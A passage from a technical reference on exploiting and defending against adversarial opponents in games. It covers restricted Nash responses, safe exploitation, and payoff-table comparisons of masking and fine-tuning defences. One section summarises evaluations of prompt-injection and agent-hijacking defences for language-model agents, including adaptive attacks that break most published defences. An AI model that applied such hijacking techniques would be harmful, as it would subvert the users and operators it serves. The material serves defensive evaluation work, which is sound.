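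A record with too few examples can be misleading even when the opponent is honest. One of the trivial opponents raised at every opportunity. Six hands after the program began using its model, the program kept raising with a very weak hand because the model predicted that the opponent would fold most weak hands. The program had seen few replies to late raises, so the prediction came almost entirely from the near-equilibrium strategy. The opponent kept raising, and the program lost heavily on that hand. The program's win rate fell for several hundred hands before it had recorded enough play to correct the model.

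Small weaknesses take even longer to detect. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling estimate in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007) that a player who is better by 10 millibets per hand needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

### Getting taught and exploited

An opponent can also create a misleading record on purpose. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves evenly at random for ten rounds, then always plays whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move so far. The opponent plays rock for those ten rounds and breaks even on average.

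In round 11, the defender plays paper and the adversary switches to scissors. Rock remains the most frequent move in the record until scissors catches up, so the adversary wins ten rounds in a row. Once scissors overtakes rock, the defender switches to rock and the adversary switches to paper. The second winning run is longer because the adversary has a longer record to outweigh.

Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the *get-taught-and-exploited problem* and credit Sandholm's 2007 article *Perspectives on Multiagent Learning*. A shorter memory does not solve it, because an adversary can just as easily mislead a player who always chooses the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one.

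A defender that updates its model no longer plays a fixed policy, but it may still update by a fixed rule. An adversary can train against that rule much as it would against a fixed policy, by treating the defender's record as part of the game's state.

### Limiting the bet on a model

Johanson and colleagues developed a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. It assumes that the opponent follows the model $\hat\pi_a$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the defender. The defender looks for the policy that achieves

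$$\max_{\pi_d}\left[\,p\,v(\pi_d,\hat\pi_a) + (1-p)\min_{\pi_a} v(\pi_d,\pi_a)\right].$$

This gives an equilibrium strategy at $p=0$ and a best response to the model at $p=1$, with no protection if the model is wrong. Johanson and colleagues prove that for any $p$ above 0, no strategy gains more against the model than the resulting one without also being more exploitable.

The rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time makes a convenient model. As $p$ rises, the best policy changes twice:

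| Value of $p$ | Defender's policy | Average gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move one-third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

The middle policy keeps two-thirds of the maximum gain at one-third of the exploitability. A simpler compromise would be to choose at random between the other two policies, but at the same exploitability of 1/3 this would gain only 1/12, half as much as the middle policy.

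Johanson and colleagues found a similar curve in Texas Hold'em. A strategy that won slightly less against the model than a pure best response was far less exploitable. They then built counter-strategies to seven poker programs, usually from about five million observed hands per program. The next table shows winnings, in millibets per hand, for the counter-strategies to a weak program called A60. The average is over all eight programs in the tournament.

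| Player | Against A60 | Against A80, another weak program | Against the near-equilibrium player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium player | 93 | 41 | 0 | 56 |
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −22 | −45 | 78 |

The best response won very large amounts from A60 but lost to every other program, including A80, which the near-equilibrium player beat. The restricted response gave up most of the gain against A60 but was much safer against the rest. Of the seven restricted responses, four had a higher average than the near-equilibrium player, but the other three had a lower one.

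Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ to keep exploitability near 100 millibets per hand, but they calculated exploitability in a reduced game that merges hands. The Leduc results show that a strategy can be much more exploitable by an opponent who distinguishes all the hands, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold in full poker.

A single value of $p$ also ignores that some situations come up much more often than others. A model may rest on a thousand observations of the first bet and only two of a late raise. Johanson and Bowling developed a follow-up method for limited data in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. Ganzfried and Sandholm, also concerned about uneven evidence, point out that the method assumes the defender can see the opponent's private cards in past hands.

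### What a player can safely risk

A stricter standard is *safe opponent exploitation*, which lets a player deviate from equilibrium only if they can still guarantee at least the value of the game on average. Risking only past winnings does not meet this standard. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a player who is $50 ahead after 50 rounds of a game with value zero and decides to risk up to $1 in each of the next 50. If the opponent was playing an equilibrium strategy all along, the $50 came from luck, and the deviation turns an average result of zero into an average loss.

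Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded in 2011 that a player can never deviate from equilibrium and keep its guarantee. Their later paper, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), corrects this, showing that safe deviations are possible in games where the opponent can make a mistake that loses value even against an equilibrium strategy. The player may risk what it has gained from such mistakes, but not what it has gained from luck.

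Rock-paper-scissors offers no safe gain because mixing the three moves evenly scores 0 on average against every opponent, even a weak one. Suppose a defender mixes evenly at first and then favours paper in some round. An adversary who knows the plan can play scissors in that round and mix evenly in the others. The defender's average total is then below 0, so only mixing evenly in every round is safe.

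Suppose the opponent has a fourth move, a blank, which loses to all the others. A defender who mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly is certain to gain a point whenever the opponent plays a blank. After one blank, the defender can play paper once without risking its guarantee. At worst, the opponent plays scissors, and the defender loses the point it gained and goes back to mixing evenly.

Poker players can make mistakes of this kind, such as folding an unbeatable hand, but these can be hard to recognise. A player who folds usually doesn't show the cards, so the defender may not be able to tell whether the fold was a mistake. To stay safe, the defender can count a gain from the fold only if it knows the fold was a mistake.

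The accounting also requires a known equilibrium, which programs for large forms of poker can only approximate. A separate paper, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), extends the approach to approximate equilibria. It redefines the value the player must protect, so its guarantee differs from the original's.

### Switching between prepared policies

Johanson and colleagues needed up to a day to calculate a restricted Nash response, which was too long to do during a match, so they prepared four in advance and used a standard learning rule to choose among them based on their winnings. In matches of 1,000 hands against two unfamiliar programs, the resulting player won more than the near-equilibrium player. The same rule did poorly with four ordinary best responses, so its success depended on having robust policies to choose from.

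*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) studies faster switching in a pursuit game. Two pursuers try to catch an evader among obstacles that often hide it. The pursuers have nine prepared policies, each trained against one of nine types of evader, and can switch between them at every step. They do not know the evader's type, which stays fixed throughout a game.

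The obvious method, using the policy trained against the most likely type, can fail even when the probabilities are right. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent always plays the same move, which is rock with probability 40%, scissors with probability 35% and paper with probability 25%. Paper beats the most likely type but averages 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, while rock averages 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10.

Kalanther and colleagues compared two classifiers with a switcher trained directly on reward. The first classifier learned from games in which the pursuers never changed policy, and its accuracy began to fall after about five steps of real use. The second learned from games played with its own switching and generally became more accurate as a game went on. The reward-trained switcher still earned 11.2% more reward than the second classifier and 19.8% more than the first. It often chose a policy other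 than the one matched to the evader's true type.

In another test, the pursuers were told the evader's true type partway through a game and used the matched policy from then on. The later they were told, the worse they did, and with a long enough delay they did worse than the reward-trained switcher, which was never told the type. Kalanther and colleagues suggest that earlier switching had led to situations that were missing from the matched policy's training. A defender that identifies its opponent correctly may therefore still need policies that work from unusual positions.

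These results don't show how well any of the methods would work against deception, because the evader's type came from a known distribution and no evader imitated one type before switching to another.

### Learning when the opponent learns too

Even measuring what the defender could have earned is difficult against an opponent that adapts. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the adversary played rock ten times and then scissors ten times. Always playing rock would have scored +10 against those recorded moves. But an adaptive adversary would have responded with paper, so the record is a poor guide to how well always playing rock would have done.

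*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* uses a measure that allows for this:

$$\max_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v\bigl(\pi^*,R(\pi^*)\bigr)-v(\pi_t,g_t)\right].$$

Here $R(\pi^*)$ is how the adversary would eventually respond to a defender that always used $\pi^*$. In game $t$, the defender used $\pi_t$ and the adversary used $g_t$. The sum, called *policy regret*, is how much the defender lost by not committing to the best fixed policy from the start.

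The paper's algorithm learns from incomplete observations. It keeps one policy for a block of games so that the adversary's response has time to settle, but changes policy early if the results contradict the model behind that policy. The limit on a block's length doubles each time. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total regret over $T$ games grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so playing 100 times as many games reduces the bound on average regret per game to about one-tenth. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve a better dependence on $T$ in general.

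The main guarantee requires three conditions, which also show where learning from an opponent remains risky:

- **The adversary has a limited memory.** Its response can depend only on the defender's policies in a fixed number of recent games, by a rule that never changes. An adversary that waits for a prearranged round to spring a trap falls outside this condition.
- **The adversary responds smoothly.** A small change in the defender's policy can cause only a limited change in the response. In rock-paper-scissors, an exact best response can jump from one move to another after a tiny change in the defender's probabilities, so this condition generally excludes such an adversary.
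- **The observations are informative enough.** Differences in how the game works must show up within a short run of observations. The defender can cope with a coarse view, but not if it permanently hides a difference that the defender needs to learn.

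## Comparing the defences on equal terms

Published results for masking, concealment and retraining come from games with different opponents and amounts of attacker effort, so nobody can rank the defences by comparing their percentages. For example, the capture-the-flag masks faced three fixed rules, while the defended Go programs faced adversaries trained specially to beat them. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), makes the same complaint about research on machine-learning defences in general, saying that papers differ so much in assumptions and methods that readers often cannot compare their results.

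### A procedure for the comparison

A fair comparison puts every defence into one payoff table, with a row for each version of the defender and a column for each opponent.

1. Start every defence from the same agent, and give that agent, undefended, a row of its own. Record how much extra training each defence used.
2. Play every row against normal opponents, the known adversary and a motionless opponent.
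3. Train fresh adversaries against each row with its defence switched on. Allow every row the same number of training runs, the same compute per run and the same choice of starting points.
4. Pick the strongest adversary for each row using one set of games, then measure its win rate on new games. The best of several noisy scores is often a lucky one.
5. Report the average result at the expected share of hostile games, the worst result against any opponent, and the compute the attacker needed.

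The capture-the-flag planner already does some of this, since it compares its masks with the full view. Frost and colleagues simulate each pairing 20 times during the search and rerun the masks in the final solution 100 times.

The closest thing to a published standard for the third step concerns language models. NIST advises researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took this approach with an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The attackers developed their attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, as in step 4.

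*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) recommends testing each defence against both existing attacks and attacks tailored to it, and counts the attacker as successful if any one of them works. This is the reason to report the worst column as well as an average.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares defences on nearly equal terms. One attacker uses a fixed web page and knows nothing about the defence. Another refines its page against each defended agent for up to 10 rounds. A third reuses pages refined against a different agent, without querying the target. A designer can estimate how much it helps to deny attackers access to the agent from the gap between the second and third attackers' results.

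Win rates don't measure all of a defence's drawbacks. For language-model agents, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes also recording how much of its ordinary usefulness the defended agent keeps, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much overhead the defence adds.

### How much compute the attacker should get

Testing every defence against the same attack budget can make them all look good if that budget is small. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a test should not artificially restrict the attacker's compute. They attacked 12 published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

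Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works at all, and they say that their figures do not rank the defences. Ranking them requires equal budgets. A designer can both test and rank the defences by raising the budget in equal steps for each one and plotting the adversary's win rate at each step.

The plot also gives the cost of attack. Tseng and colleagues define it as the least compute needed to train an adversary that reaches a chosen win rate $w$ while using no more compute per move than the defender:

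$$C_w(\pi_d) = \min\{\,c : \text{an adversary trained with compute } c \text{ wins at least a share } w\,\}.$$

An experiment can only put an upper limit on the compute needed to train the adversary, because another training method may use less. The amount also depends on the choice of $w$. Against the Go program that had gone through nine rounds of defence, one adversary won 81% of games after using 5% of the defender's training compute, and another won 91% after using 9%.

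The result can also depend on luck in training. Czempin and Gleave trained five defenders from different random starting weights and three adversaries against each. In Laser Tag, some of the self-play defenders resisted attack and others did not, so testing only one could have made self-play look either robust or vulnerable.

An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The attacker presumably failed at some tasks however often it tried, so measuring the success rate over repeated attempts is better than calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

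### The payoff table for You Shall Not Pass

Gleave and colleagues measured how often each of two blockers beat three versions of the runner. "Fine-tuned" here means after mixed training. The thresholds and mixtures below are this reference's own calculations, not results from their paper.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Known adversary wins | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47% | 86% | 86% |
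| Masked | 78% | 1% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned | 57% | About 10% | 57% |

Suppose the runner meets the known adversary in a share $p$ of its games and the normal blocker in the rest. The blockers' average win rates, in percent, are then

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{unchanged}} &= 47(1-p) + 86p = 47 + 39p,\\
L_{\text{masked}} &= 78(1-p) + 1p = 78 - 77p,\\
L_{\text{fine-tuned}} &= 57(1-p) + 10p = 57 - 47p.
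\end{aligned}$$

The designer wants the lowest of the three. The unchanged and fine-tuned runners are equally good when $47 + 39p = 57 - 47p$, which gives $p = 10/86$, or about 12%. The fine-tuned and masked runners are equally good when $57 - 47p = 78 - 77p$, which gives $p = 21/30$, or 70%. The unchanged runner is therefore best when $p$ is below about 12%, the fine-tuned one between about 12% and 70%, and the masked one above 70%.

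Even when more than 70% of games are attacks, the mask's lead is small. It does 9 percentage points better than fine-tuning if every game is an attack, and 21 points worse if none is. A designer who cannot retrain the runner can choose only between the first two rows, and masking is then better when $47 + 39p$ exceeds $78 - 77p$, which happens above about 27%.

These thresholds are approximate. Chance could change the 10-point gap between the unchanged and fine-tuned runners against the normal blocker by more than 4 points, so the lower threshold could be anywhere from about 7% to 16%. The upper threshold depends heavily on the rounded figure of 10%. Masking would become the best choice at 84% if the true figure were 5%, and at 60% if it were 15%.

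### When the opponent chooses

An opponent who can choose between the two blockers will not use each one a fixed share of the time. If the designer must commit to one runner, the fine-tuned one is safest, because neither blocker beats it more than 57% of the time.

The designer can also draw a runner at random before each game and keep the draw secret. Suppose it uses the unchanged runner with probability $q$ and the masked one otherwise. The normal blocker wins $47q + 78(1-q) = 78 - 31q$ percent of games, and the adversary wins $86q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 85q$ percent. The opponent will pick whichever is higher, so the designer does best by making them equal:

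$$78 - 31q = 1 + 85q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{77}{116} \approx 0.66.$$

Either blocker then wins about 57% of games, compared with 86% if the opponent knows it faces the unchanged runner and 78% if it knows it faces the masked one. This is a large improvement for the runner and requires no retraining.

With the fine-tuned runner in place of the masked one, the same calculation gives

$$57 - 10q = 10 + 76q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{47}{86} \approx 0.55,$$

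and either blocker wins about 51.5% of games.

Adding the masked runner to this second mixture would make it worse. An opponent who uses the adversary in 10/86 of its games, about 12%, wins 51.5% against both the unchanged and the fine-tuned runner. Against the masked runner, the same opponent wins $78 - 77 \times 0.116$, or about 69%. This opponent therefore wins more than 51.5% against any mixture that includes the masked runner.

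The table leaves out a third kind of opponent, an adversary that could recognise the runner from its first few steps and adapt.

### What fresh adversaries do to the table

All these results depend on the attacker never training again. Gleave and colleagues trained blockers against the fine-tuned runner, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner.

| Runner | Normal blocker | Known adversary | Fresh adversary |
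|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47% | 86% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned | 57% | About 10% | At least about 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% | Not reported, but at least 78% is possible |

The unchanged runner has the same figure twice because the known adversary was trained against it. The paper describes no adversary trained against the masked runner, so the figure for the best available attack is missing. It must be at least 78%, the normal blocker's figure.

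NIST recommends comparing defences on a Pareto plot of ordinary performance against robustness. A defence is a poor choice if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. When only the known adversary is considered, none of the three runners is a poor choice by this standard. With fresh adversaries, the unchanged runner does better than the fine-tuned one in normal play and at least about as well under attack, so fine-tuning no longer has an advantage.

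The mixture of these two runners also fails. The new blockers that beat the fine-tuned runner beat the original too, so an attacker can use one blocker against both without knowing which runner was drawn.

Whether masking survives depends on the missing number. Call it $m$, and let $p$ now be the share of games against fresh adversaries. The masked runner does better than the unchanged one when

$$78 + (m - 78)p < 47 + 39p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{31}{117 - m}.$$

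If $m$ is 78, masking is worthwhile when more than about 79% of games are attacks. If $m$ is 82, the threshold rises to about 89%. If $m$ is 86 or above, masking is never worthwhile against attackers who adapt.

### An experiment to find the missing number

The test should compare six defenders:

- the unchanged runner;
- the masked runner;
- the runner after mixed fine-tuning;
- a runner with the same fine-tuning but with the mask on throughout;
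- a runner with a full view, fine-tuned for equally long against the normal blocker alone;
- a secret draw between the unchanged and masked runners, with probabilities 0.66 and 0.34.

The fourth defender is a fairer test of masking, because the original masked runner never trained with the mask. The fifth would show how much of any change comes from more training alone. The adversary facing the sixth should train against the draw, since an adversary trained against only one of the runners might miss an attack that works on both.

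Each defender should face ten new adversaries, five starting from random weights and five from the normal blocker. Each adversary should train for 20 million timesteps, as in the original study. That makes 60 training runs and 1.2 billion timesteps. At the original speed of about eight hours per run on four processor cores, one four-core machine would finish the attacks in about 20 days.

The experimenters should save every adversary at regular intervals, choose the copy that does best against each defender, and play 1,000 new games with it. That many games is enough to distinguish 78% from 86%, because chance moves the difference by only about 3 points. They should also record contacts between the two bodies. If any adversary is still improving, they should extend adversary training by the same amount for every defender.

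A quicker check, which needs no training, would be to play the masked runner against the blockers that beat the fine-tuned one. If these blockers win more than 86% of games, that is enough to show that the masked runner does worse than the unchanged runner on both measures.

Even the full experiment would cover only one original network. Training five more from scratch would take 3.4 billion timesteps before any attack began, assuming 680 million timesteps each, the lower end of the original range.

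### Choosing a defence

The percentages below apply to You Shall Not Pass, and a designer should recalculate them for any other agent. "Experiment" means someone measured the effect in at least one game, and "theory" means the advice is based on a proof or an argument.

| Question | Situation | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hidden input matter to the task? | No, as with a channel for meaningless messages | Remove it and train without it | Experiment in Simple Push; theory for ideal players |
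| | Yes, as with a blocker about to tackle | Keep it and improve the defender's response | Experiment |
| How many opponents are hostile? | Known adversary in under 12% of games | Leave the agent unchanged | Arithmetic from experiment |
| | Known adversary in 12% to 70% | Fine-tune against a mix of opponents | Arithmetic from experiment |
| | Known adversary in over 70% | Mask | Arithmetic from experiment |
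| | Attackers can train against the defended agent | Choose by results against fresh adversaries, and limit outsiders' practice games | Experiment for retraining; theory for the limit, and no result for the masked runner |
| Can the designer retrain the agent? | No, and the attacks are known | Mask above 27%, or choose masks from a payoff table that includes the full view | Arithmetic from experiment; experiment in capture the flag |
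| | Yes | Try to correct the error before hiding the input | Theory; experiments support it only against known attacks |
| Is the game zero-sum? | Yes | Use a mask only to make up for a flaw in the defender | Theory |
| | No, and the opponent moves first and knows whether the defender will look | Consider visibly not looking | Theory; experiment with human bargainers |
| Do teammates need to coordinate? | Yes, by watching one another | Keep teammates in view and hide only what the adversary controls | Theory |
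| | Yes, by messages, most of them honest | Vote over random groups of messages | Theory and experiment |
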